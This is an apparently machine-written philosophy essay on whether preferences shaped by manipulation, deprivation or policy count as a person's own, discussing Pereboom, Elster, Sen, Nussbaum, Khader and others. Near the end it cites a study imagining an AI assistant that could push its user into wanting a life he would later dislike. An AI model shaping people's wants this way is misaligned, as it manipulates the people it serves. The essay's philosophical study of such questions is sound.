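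The philosopher Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a standard test case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes a description in which she buys the clothes her husband likes and willingly moves to a new city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant. Unlike Friedman's wife, she has no rebellious feelings about the dishes, so she easily passes a test of inner harmony. Natalie Stoljar holds that the Deferential Wife still isn't autonomous insofar as she acts on the false view that a woman's worth depends on pleasing men.

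The usual objection is that this builds a moral judgment into the definition. The wife is mistaken about what women are worth, but people can be mistaken about most things and still govern themselves. Friedman, whose own example seriously weakened the hierarchical account, shares this objection and considers it disrespectful to tell such women that they lack autonomy. Another worry is that the view would let a designer argue that people with bad values don't govern themselves, so correcting those values takes no autonomy from them, which is a return to step 4.

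Relational theorists can avoid this by not judging what the wife wants. Walsh argues in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* that neutral conditions on a person's past, present and future are enough to reveal the effects of an oppressive upbringing. One would ask whether the wife had a chance to form interests of her own and whether she could still do so. Somebody could investigate both questions without first deciding how much a good wife should defer.

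### Pereboom's manipulation argument

Sally's case gives the sceptic a new opening. If her values aren't hers because psychologists caused them, somebody has to explain why the values that her parents caused were hers. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, defends an argument of this kind. It is about whether anyone deserves blame, but it carries over easily to ownership. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum decides for selfish reasons to kill someone called White:

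1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum thinks the matter over. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will decide to kill.
2. Someone programs Plum in advance to reason in that selfish way.
3. Plum grows up in a selfish society that instils the same tendencies.
4. Plum acquires the tendencies in the ordinary way, in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

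Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum is not responsible in the button case. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ enough to change the verdict, and concludes that nobody is responsible for an act determined by causes beyond their control.

In the button case, Pereboom takes care not to make Plum a mere puppet. Plum's desire to kill agrees with his higher-order desires, and he is often selfish anyway. Pereboom invents a unit of selfishness, and the neuroscientists induce 15 units, just enough to produce the decision. If Plum had recently had a good pay rise, it would have taken 16, so he is not acting on an irresistible urge. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) nevertheless disputes the case, arguing that such direct interference would stop Plum from acting intentionally at all.

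Upbringing is usually slower than implantation, but speed can't matter much in itself. New parents and religious converts sometimes report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and few people would say that a mother's devotion to her baby isn't her own. Implantation could also be slow, since a team of psychologists could spend ten years turning Sally into Chuck. Gradual change matters mainly because it usually gives a person time to compare each new want with the rest of what she values.

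A better answer is that a small child has no settled values to override. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* recommends pairing a historical condition for developed adults with a nonhistorical theory for toddlers. In Mele's example of influence on someone who doesn't yet exist, a goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do what she wants thirty years later. She didn't bypass Ernie's capacities, because he had none when she acted. Mele argues that even someone who has to accept that Ernie is responsible need not say the same of Sally. So even if parents may give a child her first values, it doesn't follow that the engineer may replace an adult's.

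The chance to revise one's values also matters. Mele imagines Mabel, who can instantly undo any change that manipulators make to her mind. She is plausibly responsible for her actions whatever her history, since she could have removed any value she didn't want. Ordinary people have a much weaker version of this power, which many upbringings strengthen, if only because parents, teachers and friends disagree. Weimer notes, however, that a manipulator can leave someone's power of reflection intact and make the implanted values so central that she uses them to judge everything else. Sally did reflect, but to have a real chance to revise her values, she would have needed some values, or some friends, that the psychologists hadn't influenced.

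A person's values can fail to be her own even when nobody else controls her. De Marco and Cyr describe a case in which a freak electromagnetic storm changes a kind woman overnight, in much the way that the psychologists changed Sally. Anyone who thinks she isn't responsible can't be reacting to a manipulator, because there isn't one. This counts against the view, held by some philosophers, that the trouble is another agent's control. But a manipulator does a further injury that a storm can't, by taking control of her.

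The philosopher Eddy Nahmias pointed out a related difference. If Plum had been a kinder man, an ordinary upbringing might not have led him to murder, but people tend to assume that the neuroscientists would have increased the dose. Pereboom replies that their machine can't produce more than 15 units. That limit is fair in a thought experiment, but most engineers can try again when an influence fails. A person has less say over an influence that somebody adjusts until it works than over one that would have been the same whatever she did.

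Determinism also seems less important than Pereboom suggests. De Marco and Cyr discuss Paru, whom manipulators change much as they changed Sally, but in a world that isn't deterministic. Until the last moment, nothing determines whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. If Paru isn't responsible either, determinism can't fully explain why Sally isn't, though a committed sceptic may conclude instead that nobody is ever responsible.

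Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He starts with the ordinary Plum, whom an open-minded person has no decisive reason to consider not responsible. If there is no important difference between neighbouring cases, that person should keep an open mind about the button case too. Pereboom says that nobody should give priority to their intuitions about ordinary cases, but it is hard to see why the intuition about the button should have priority either. Pereboom also concedes that a person whose intuitions differ from his need not be irrational. His argument therefore can't establish that upbringing is as bad as implantation, although it makes it harder to claim that the difference is obvious.

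Even if Pereboom is right, step 4 of the original argument doesn't follow. He denies that wrongdoers deserve blame, but he would still say that a husband's abuse ought not to happen, even if the husband can't control it. He could say the same of what the psychologists did. The engineer assumed that a person can't lose anything she doesn't own in the sceptic's demanding sense, but Sally lost the kindness she had spent years acquiring. Followers of Kant also point out that someone who learns that all her wants have outside causes still has to decide what to do, because that fact doesn't settle which reasons she should act on.

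### What ownership permits

Because a preference with outside causes can still be a person's own, the engineer can't conclude that he may replace it just because something else produced it. The person's later approval is also weak evidence that the change was acceptable, since the engineer may have installed that approval too. Sally might defend her new values sincerely and at length. Her case is extreme, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such wholesale reprogramming from everyday tactics like guilt trips, which may leave most of a person's values unchanged.

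A person's own preference can still be terrible. Chuck worked to become a wholehearted killer, so he has a better claim to own his values than most people. Others may still argue with him and may certainly stop him. Frankfurt says that willing a desire freely implies nothing about what the desire is for. A person may also fully identify with a trivial desire, such as the desire to flick away a crumb, without caring about it.

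A preference can be a person's own and still change in response to evidence or argument, because these work through her capacity to revise what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who was the author of his own actions when he killed Desdemona, even though jealousy had led him to believe falsely that she was unfaithful. If someone had persuaded him in time that she was faithful, he would have stopped wanting to kill her and would have been just as self-governing.

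## Do preferences formed under deprivation count for less?

Suppose Meena, a farmer, has never learned to read. The school near her village took only boys when she was a child, and nobody has offered her lessons since. When a charity asks the villagers whether they would like evening classes, she says she doesn't want any. She seems content, and nobody implanted this preference while she slept, as the psychologists did with Sally's. The charity has to decide whether her answer is a good reason to spend its money on something else.

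### Sour grapes and character planning

Elster would ask how Meena came to her view. He reserved the term "adaptive preference" for changes like the fox's, in which a person gives up an earlier want without intending to or noticing why. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum lists some changes that he excluded. Elster excluded learning from experience because it tends to be permanent, whereas a person with adaptive preferences may prefer the city while living there and the country after moving back. He also excluded wants that somebody else deliberately induces.

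Meena may not fit this account, because she may never have wanted to go to school. She would fit it, as the fox does, if at six she had cried when her brother left for lessons and by ten was saying school was for people who couldn't do real work.

She could also have reached much the same place on purpose. At fifteen she might have seen that nobody was going to teach her and that longing to learn made her miserable, and thrown herself into farming until she cared about that instead. Elster calls this character planning and doesn't object to it, or at least not for the same reasons. He notes that planners can match their wants to their options exactly, while sour grapes tends to overshoot. Planners also usually come to think better of what they can have, rather than worse of what they can't, as the fox does. But Elster doubted how much planning can achieve, and in his preface he admits that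 an earlier book was too enthusiastic about the idea that people can choose their own character.

Both versions of Meena have wants that fit their options, so Elster needs to explain why only one of them has a problem. Colburn finds three explanations in Elster's book and argues that each fails.

1. Adaptation is a "purely causal process", whereas planners engineer the change. But planning has causes too, and it works by causing new wants. Unless planners can escape the laws of physics, causation can't be the difference.
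2. Adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. This seems closer, but people acquire many harmless preferences unconsciously. Hardly anyone sets out to become hungry or sleepy, and those desires don't threaten anyone's autonomy.
3. Drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences shape planned ones. Colburn takes this the most seriously and has counterexamples in both directions. A woman who is always hungry might deliberately teach herself to like cheap food so that she can eat more of it, which is planning in the service of an ordinary desire. And Friedman's obedient wife, from the dispute over Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories, may want obedient desires only because her society offers so little to independent-minded women. In that case, her meta-preference is itself a case of sour grapes.

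Colburn also thinks Elster argues in a circle. Elster couldn't find a satisfactory definition of autonomy, so he treated it as "a mere residual", whatever is left after removing the desires that bad mechanisms have shaped. But he also needs autonomy to explain why those mechanisms are bad.

Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, had instead proposed that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. For example, a fox that still ranks sweet fruit above mice, but ranks these sweet grapes below mice, has preferences that don't fit together. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* also looks for a fault in the reasoning, and argues that some people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. These proposals explain what is wrong with a half-finished adaptation, but a thorough one can be coherent. If Meena thinks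 reading is a waste of time for everybody, including her brother, her preferences fit together.

### Influences that have to stay hidden

Colburn begins his own account by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself only if she would judge her aims to be valuable on reflection, and if nothing undermines the independence of that reflection. Covert influence is one thing that undermines it. Colburn calls an influence covert when it explains a person's preference only as long as she doesn't know that it does.

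He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. People who learn about the trick may still want ice cream, but they will either have found some other reason to want it or regard the craving as an intrusion. Either way, the original explanation no longer holds.

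An influence isn't covert just because the person never thought about it. Colburn imagines a talented geneticist and pianist who goes into cancer research without ever consciously weighing the two careers. She could still have explained her choice. The fox can't explain its belief that the grapes are sour and go on holding it, because its only ground for the belief is that they are too high. A character planner can fully explain how her wants changed and still have them.

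On Colburn's account, Meena's preference rests on covert influence if she says that reading is dull but thinks so only because nobody would teach her. It doesn't if she says that the school wouldn't take her, so she gave up on it and learned to farm instead. The account handles self-deception well, but deprivation is a different problem. In the second case Meena has gone without schooling for just as long, and her preference passes the test because she is honest about how poor her options were. Colburn adds in a footnote that there may still be something wrong with the situation of the woman who taught herself to like cheap food. He also proposes the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition of independence, so passing his test doesn't prove that a preference is autonomous.

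### What contentment proves

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was more interested in what other people conclude from someone's acceptance of deprivation than in how that acceptance comes about. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made satisfied with his lot. Sen denies that such a person is doing well just because he is happy. Happiness is part of what makes a life go well, but a standard of living also depends on what the person can do.

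Sen thinks desire has a similar defect. People whom society has treated badly "may have the courage to desire little", and they may not desire something they would value because they lack hope. He still accepts desires as evidence of what people value, but he thinks their strength is a biased measure for comparing people. If a council spends its education budget wherever demand is strongest, it will fund a second library in a prosperous suburb that badly wants one before it funds anything in Meena's village, which has asked for nothing.

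One of Sen's examples, which Nussbaum retells, is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, even though widows in India tend to have particularly poor health and nutrition. The survey asked about health, so it bears more directly on what the widows believed, or were willing to tell an official, than on what they wanted. Few of them can have preferred being ill. The survey is good evidence for Sen's narrower claim that self-reports can hide deprivation.

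Nussbaum accepts Sen's use of adaptation but thinks Elster condemned far too much. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea, and are probably better off for it. She herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. That wish faded because she couldn't achieve it, without any deliberate planning, so her change of heart has the same structure as the fox's. But it would be strange to call it a misfortune. She argues that distinguishing her case from Meena's requires a theory of which goods people have a right to.

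Deprivation can also make wants stronger, which raises the same problem. The philosopher Richard Brandt discussed a man who grew up fatherless during the Depression, became wealthy, and still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread to save for his old age. Brandt considered the man's desire for money exaggerated. Nussbaum points out that calling this desire exaggerated requires some view of how much money it is reasonable to want.

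Her own theory lists central capabilities, which are things a person must be able to do or be to live with dignity, such as taking part in politics and learning to read. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would give no weight to a habitual preference against having one of them, and full weight to an equally habitual preference for having it. This is openly one-sided, but the aim is to make the capability available, and people may decline to use it. Meena can therefore refuse to attend a class, but her refusal counts for very little in deciding whether there should be one.

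These are separate questions, and much of the dispute about adaptive preferences comes from treating them as one. *Disability, rationality, and justice* likewise distinguishes preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's own interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy, and argues that only the first kind are irrational. Meena may be sensible to skip the lessons, given how busy she is, even if a government would be wrong to cite her answer when it closes the school.

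For Nussbaum, desire still has a supporting role in the argument, so it matters how Meena came not to want schooling, even if everybody should have access to it whatever they want. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, Nussbaum met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. Afterwards they demanded water, electricity and a health visitor, and she reports that they wouldn't choose to return to their old way of life. Their opinion is better evidence now that they have tried both ways of living. But the programme had tried to make them discontented, so it partly produced their approval of the result.

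### Taking the contented at their word

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more directly. He argues that many that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. In his view, a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, whether or not she ever does reflect. If Meena would still be glad, after thinking over her life, that she had put her effort into the farm, the lack of a school doesn't make her preference defective. Bruckner also disputes the idea that someone who aims low to avoid frustration must be wasting her life.

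This has the merit of treating Meena like anyone else. Nobody questions the preferences of a lawyer who long ago stopped wanting to be a novelist. But her appraisal may have the same origin as the preference it is supposed to check, as it did for Friedman's obedient wife. Bruckner admits that more work is needed on what kind of reflection should count. People can endorse inconsistent preferences, and requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. Someone who has never read anything would find it hard to learn even an ordinary amount about reading just by thinking.

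Many ordinary people seem to share Bruckner's reluctance to find fault. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey study, asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence and found that they tended to see her accepting attitude as rational, free and part of who she is. This counts against treating her attitude as obviously irrational, though it doesn't show that the respondents are right.

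The philosopher Serene Khader agrees that people in Meena's position are usually reasonable, but she doesn't think their endorsement settles the matter. Under her 2011 definition, quoted in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she probably wouldn't have formed it in better ones. The definition doesn't require the change to be unconscious or irrational, so it can cover the Meena who knows exactly why she gave up on school.

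*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes three mistakes that Khader warns outsiders about. Outsiders may assume that someone making the best of a bad situation prefers that situation. They may overlook a trade-off. For instance, a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV may be protecting her income and physical safety, and may care about her health as much as anyone. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. Khader thinks people with adaptive preferences generally want what is good for them in most parts of their lives, though not in all.

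She proposes that outsiders start with a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned. The charity would ask Meena about her life before deciding what her answer meant. It might find that the class clashes with the evening milking, that her husband would be furious, or that the only books are in a language nobody in the village speaks. It would then have good reason to change the class or deal with her husband's objections, but no reason to change Meena. If Meena turned out to believe that girls can't learn, she and the charity could argue about that.

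Ann Cudd, who wrote the review, doubts that Khader has shown that such preferences are autonomous. Khader rejects some theories of autonomy partly because they would encourage people to abandon their own systems of value. But a person may lack autonomy even if it is disrespectful to tell her so. Cudd also asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive when nothing is wrong with it and the person is only choosing among bad options, which seems a fair complaint. Khader admits that people who really don't prefer to flourish, even after discussion, are the hard cases for her theory.

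### Did the preferences ever change?

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues that most of these women never had adaptive preferences. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, given all the relevant information, so a person can prefer something she neither desires nor expects to get. On this definition, the fox always preferred the grapes because it was disposed to jump for them if they came within reach.

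One of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. According to Baber, she would have ranked her options like this:

1. a home without beatings
2. a home with occasional beatings
3. no home and no beatings

She thought the first was impossible, so she chose the second. When she found that her own family would take her back, she left, as anyone with that ranking would. Baber suggests that the women in Andhra Pradesh similarly learned that improvement was feasible and demanded what they had wanted all along. In Jeffrey's terms, the awareness programme changed P but not u, as the news about caffeine did for Nora.

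Baber contrasts them with the bank employees whom robbers took hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with her captors, and later said that a person's values change in such a situation. The hostages weren't eager to be rescued when they had the chance, so Baber accepts that their preferences had really changed.

This is a useful corrective, and it fits Vasanti's case well. It fits less well where people learn new values along with new facts, because Baber counts ignorance of other moral codes as missing information. The share of Nigerian women who said in surveys that a husband may beat his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many respondents were describing the local rules, and gave a different answer once they knew that other people lived by different ones. Some probably were, but others may have changed their minds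 about what a wife deserves. If we define preference so that they preferred the new rules all along, real changes of preference become very hard to detect.

Baber would expect Meena to want lessons if she knew she could have them and what they were like. The charity can test this by offering her some.

### Widening options and altering wants

The charity could open a free class at a convenient hour, tell Meena about it, and let her decide. Or it could try to change Meena herself, either so that she wants lessons or so that she is happier without them. Both approaches may match her wants to her situation, but they differ in what the charity learns and what Meena gets.

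Once there is a class that Meena could really attend, her answer, even if it is "no", is much better evidence of what she wants than it was before. Elster suggested a test of this kind, which Nussbaum quotes. If a person wants to do something and is free to do it or not, then necessity can't have shaped the want. If the charity instead works on Meena's wants until she says "yes", it learns only that its methods are effective.

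Baber compares life-improvement with life-adjustment to show how they differ for Meena herself. A dieter who loves bread and strong cheese learns to stop craving them, but would still eat the cheese if it weren't fattening, and would be better off with a convincing low-calorie Stilton. Adjustment gives the dieter peace of mind, but improvement would provide the cheese as well. Likewise, a course in contentment might make Meena feel better about being illiterate, but she still couldn't read the label on a medicine bottle.

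Sometimes no improvement is possible, and then adjusting is better than longing for one. But whoever would have to pay for an improvement has a motive to call it impossible. People who adjust others' preferences may also profit from the result. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that men wanted from the woman closest to them "not a forced slave but a willing one", and had used the whole of education for that purpose. A girls' school that taught only submission would have given Meena lessons but left her with fewer choices.

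The two approaches overlap in practice. The Andhra Pradesh programme told women what they could demand, but it also challenged their satisfaction with what they had. New options can also cause harm. Khader points out that a woman who starts earning may face more violence at home. Cudd replies in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the answer is to raise her income and reduce the violence.

Preferences also do not always change when options widen. LibreTexts reports a study by Tania Burchardt of British people born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. That could reflect lowered ambitions, or a sound judgement that their families needed the wages. The development researcher David Clark concluded in 2009 that the evidence gives only limited support to the adaptation argument and is sometimes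 hard to interpret. *Beyond Adaptive Preferences* (2021) questions the assumption that women naturally move away from subordination and towards flourishing once nobody imposes anything on them. If that assumption is wrong, women may take a long time to join a class that a charity simply opens to them.

The charity could still do more than wait, without using covert methods. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad who made videos about women like herself. Datania said in 1992 that when poor women saw other poor women employed as health workers, they began to think that they could learn the work too. The videos probably changed what some viewers wanted, but they did it by showing something true about what was possible, and a viewer who knew exactly how they worked could still find them persuasive. If Meena watched one about a farmer who had learned to read, visited the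 class, and still preferred to spend her evenings on the farm, the charity would have little reason left to doubt her.

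## Does changing a want count as satisfying it?

A policy can change the wants people judge it by, even when nobody has gone short of anything. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to keep the centre open to cars. Hana, a resident, enjoys driving and wants the cars to stay. If they stay, she will still want them there. If the council closes the centre to traffic, she will come to love walking through it and hate the idea of the cars coming back. The numbers measure how strongly she favours each policy.

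| Judged by | Keep the cars | Close the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hana's preferences now | 8 | 5 |
| Her preferences after years with cars | 8 | 5 |
| Her preferences after years without cars | 3 | 9 |

Hana now wants the council to keep cars in the centre, but if the council closed the centre to them, she would come to want it closed. If the council promises only to satisfy whatever preferences people end up with, it can keep that promise with either policy, because Hana will be glad of whichever one it picks.

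The numbers only compare policies within a row, so the 9 in the bottom row, though the highest in the table, is not a reason to close the centre. If we halve the bottom row to 1.5 and 4.5, it still describes someone who much prefers the closed centre, but the highest number in the table is now 8. Counting rows doesn't help either. In two of the three, people prefer cars, but those two rows list the same preferences, and the top row would show a preference for closure if the council had closed the centre twenty years ago. To break the tie, the council needs a reason to trust one set of preferences over the other, or a standard that isn't a preference.

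### A measuring rod that changes length

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker calls preferences the measuring rod of economic welfare and asks how anyone can evaluate an economic system with a rod that changes along with the system. He suspects that economists such as Stigler and Becker kept assuming fixed preferences because they saw no other way to judge policies by what individuals want. But *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) suggests that a rod that changes length might still be useful if we knew how it changed.

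Von Weizsäcker's proposal assumes that people come to favour what they are used to. If someone who has x would rather have y, she will still prefer y to x once she is used to y. For example, a Berliner who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences adaptive. He uses the word more broadly than Elster does, to cover getting used to something better as well as giving something up.

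He then defines an improvement path as a series of changes, each of which the person welcomes at the time. Hana would vote against closing the centre tomorrow. But she might welcome closing one street on Sundays for a market, and a year later she might like the market enough to want the street closed all week. Several such steps could lead to a centre without cars. Von Weizsäcker's condition is that no improvement path ever leads back to where it started. If that holds, along with some technical assumptions, there is a fixed function V that ranks all the options:

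V(y) > V(x) exactly when an improvement path leads from x to y

V doesn't change when Hana's preferences do, so the council could use it as a standard for comparing outcomes. If a series of welcome steps leads from the open centre to the closed one, V ranks the closed centre higher, and no such series leads back.

The condition fails for people who tire of whatever they have. They could go round in circles for ever, welcoming every step. It can also fail for people who like what they are used to, as one of von Weizsäcker's own examples shows. Put in terms of Hana's town, it goes like this:

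- People used to cars rank trams first, then cars, then bicycles.
- People used to trams rank bicycles first, then trams, then cars.
- People used to bicycles rank cars first, then bicycles, then trams.

Each ranking is consistent, and people always stand by a change they wanted. Yet the town can go from cars to trams to bicycles and back to cars, with everyone in favour of each change.

To rule out such circles, von Weizsäcker assumes that people always prefer more of everything, that tiny changes in the goods or in a person's tastes never reverse a strict preference, and that different sets of tastes differ in a sufficiently regular way. These assumptions are reasonable for quantities of bread and wine but fit policies less well, because a town can't have a fraction of a tram line. He notes that his 2005 proof doesn't carry over directly to goods that come only in whole units.

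People may also get stuck with an option that is better than anything close to it but worse than something further away. The 2005 theorem rules this out by assuming that someone with a given budget ends up wanting the same things wherever she starts. Von Weizsäcker thinks this has happened with health care. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system, but he guesses that V would rank one of the three above the others. Two of the countries could then do better by switching, though neither would want to.

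In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg raises two objections. The first is to the assumption that people would rather follow an improvement path than stay where they are. This is plausible for learning the piano but much less so for drinking and smoking. A drinker might welcome each slightly larger glass, but might have refused the first if he had seen where the path led. Von Weizsäcker suggests that smokers may be stuck at a poor option because quitting takes more willpower than they have. But V ranks quitting above smoking only if each step towards quitting is welcome, and for many smokers the welcome steps were the ones that led them into smoking.

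This seems to me the most serious problem with the proposal. The condition prevents improvement paths from going in circles, but a path that never circles back can still lead to a worse outcome.

Vanberg's other objection is that V could justify coercion. If V ranks the closed centre higher, the council might skip the Sunday market and close everything at once, as a parent forces a child to practise the piano. Von Weizsäcker says he values people's freedom to choose, but Vanberg points out that someone who only wants to let people choose doesn't need to know which option is truly better.

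### Four other standards

The council could ask which policy would make Hana happier. Unlike her preferences, her happiness might be measurable on a single scale before and after the closure, which would break the tie. The main objection is that people want things other than happiness. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his strongest desire is to solve a scientific problem. If only the quality of experience matters, falsely believing he has solved it is just as good for him as solving it. A designer who judged success by happiness would have no reason to prefer a real solution over a false belief in one. Happiness is also hard to measure in practice, since people's answers to happiness surveys depend partly on how they have felt lately.

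Another approach is to recover Hana's "true" preferences by removing errors. Thaler and Sunstein, who introduced nudges, looked to what people would choose if they had complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Economists sometimes call this preference purification. It is most convincing when people fail by their own standards, as when someone who wants a long life grabs the chips at the front of the queue.

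Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as an error. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2023) considers a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension but would benefit much more in old age if he paid £200. Theorists of rationality disagree about whether caring little about his retired self would be a mistake to correct or simply one of his preferences.

The bigger problem is that Hana may not be making any mistake. She could know everything about traffic and walking, reason perfectly, and still prefer cars before the closure and walking after it. Purification would then leave the council with two error-free sets of preferences. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes a similar example from Sunstein. Mary starts in a cheap Bronze health plan because it is the default, and has no interest in switching. If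 a different plan were the default, she would prefer that one.

Sunstein's test for a nudge is whether it makes people better off by their own judgement, but he concedes in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) that this is ambiguous. The test works well when people know beforehand what they want. For life-changing choices, Paul and Sunstein find in *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) that it may give no single answer, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

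The economist Robert Sugden would judge policies by the opportunities they offer people instead of trying to find out what people truly want. An opportunity is valuable whether or not a person's wants are consistent, and it stays open if she changes her mind. Sugden's approach explains much of what is wrong with satisfying the fox in Elster's fable by putting it off grapes, since the fox gains no new option. But the approach doesn't settle Hana's case. The open centre lets her drive to the shops and the closed one lets her walk down a quiet street, so neither set of opportunities contains the other. To say which set is larger, the council would have to consider how much each option matters to people, which means consulting their preferences again.

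More options can also leave people less in charge of their lives. Someone with hundreds of choices may give up and take the default, and some people would pay to have a temptation removed. Malte Dold, another economist, therefore argues that people need the freedom to form and question their preferences as well as a good range of options. He draws on Sen's distinction between the opportunities people have and the process by which they choose. For example, a young academic may have the opportunity to publish in a journal that her friends edit, but be under so much pressure that she doesn't ask herself whether she should. On this view, governments should care about schools, the media and other things that help people think about what to want.

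Dold's standard is the best of the four proposals for a world in which preferences keep changing. It gives the council a reason to distrust preferences that Hana has never had a chance to examine. But if she thinks carefully about cars before the closure and again ten years later, she may sincerely reach opposite conclusions. Both preferences would then deserve consideration under Dold's standard, so it wouldn't settle which one the council should follow.

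### Which self should judge?

Philosophers have mostly treated this question as a dispute between a person's earlier and later selves. The earlier self would object that a want can disappear without being satisfied.

Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't. If he wants to swim when the moon rises, he probably wants to do it only if he still feels like it then. Somebody who puts him off the idea before moonrise hasn't satisfied his desire, but no desire is left to satisfy. Parfit also imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice, and wanting it saved even if he should one day stop caring. A drug that ended his concern would leave this desire unsatisfied, because it wouldn't save Venice. So changing a want never satisfies it, though sometimes it leaves nothing to satisfy. A designer who counts only the wants that people still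 have treats every desire as conditional on its own persistence.

Parfit doubts that past desires have much authority. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he would later prefer another career. He lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile than he had thought. He asks whether he now has a reason to write poems, and expects most people to find it hard to believe that he does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the case by giving "Derek" an AI assistant that could motivate him to become a poet, a life he would then dislike.

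Even if a desire stops mattering once it is past, it doesn't follow that a designer can escape criticism by removing it. Parfit is asking what he has reason to do now that his ambition has faded by itself. If someone had removed the ambition when he was twenty, it would have been a present desire at the time, and he could have objected on that basis.

Parfit is mainly arguing against the view that a rational person should care equally about all the desires in his life. Anyone who holds this view must either act on desires he no longer has, such as an old desire to write poetry, or admit that it matters when a person has a desire. If he can ignore past desires because he doesn't have them now, it is unclear why future desires, which he also doesn't have now, should count in full.

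Future desires are especially hard to weigh against present ones when they rest on ideals. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who values sex, spontaneity and risk expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he had to give both sets of values equal weight, he might have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the young man to give equal weight to values he now considers worthless. If the young man instead expects to become wiser, and so believes that his later values will be better justified, Parfit says he has in effect already changed his mind.

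Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the other selves more of a say. He treats a person as a collective whose members exist at different times, with the present self choosing on behalf of them all. The value G of an outcome o is a weighted average of the value u that each self i gives it:

G(o) = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(o), where the weights w add up to 1

One of Pettigrew's examples is a man deciding whether to adopt a child. He now values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. If he adopts, he will value them at 4 and 128. If he gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his future self a quarter, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. A child-free life scores 12, because his values won't change if he doesn't adopt. The man should therefore adopt, and Pettigrew concludes that the government could legitimately nudge him towards it, provided that the man would also favour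 the nudge on a weighted average taken afterwards.

Another man slightly prefers parenthood beforehand, by 128 to 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 12 and a child-free life at 8. He would therefore approve of adopting both before and after, but afterwards he would be approving of a life he had come to think was worth very little. The weighted average is 99 for parenthood and 120 for staying child-free, so by this measure he should not adopt. The weighted average takes account of this loss, which asking him whether he approves would miss, even if he were asked both before and after.

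Hana's case shows two weaknesses in the method. First, the result depends on how much weight her future self gets. Keeping the cars scores 8, and closing the centre scores 5(1 − w) + 9w, where w is the future self's weight, so closing scores higher only if w is more than three-quarters. Second, the result depends on how the two selves' numbers are scaled. If we halve the future self's numbers, closing scores lower than keeping the cars at any weight. Pettigrew therefore needs a common scale for the two selves, which the table doesn't provide.

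He may be able to find one, since people do seem to roughly compare how much they cared about things at different times. The other weakness is harder to fix. The only reason the first would-be parent should adopt is that his future self will value parenthood at more than 24. A designer who can control how much people will love the result could pass the test by making them love it more. Pettigrew does let the present self ignore a future self whose values it finds morally abhorrent, so Sally, the kind woman whom Mele's psychologists turned into a killer, could have given her murderous future self no weight. But this exception would not stop a designer from implanting a harmless obsession, such as one with stamps.

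Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, argues that a person's meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have, can't always settle the matter because they often change too. For example, a man who now prefers his child-free values would prefer a father's values if he became a father.

### Becoming someone else

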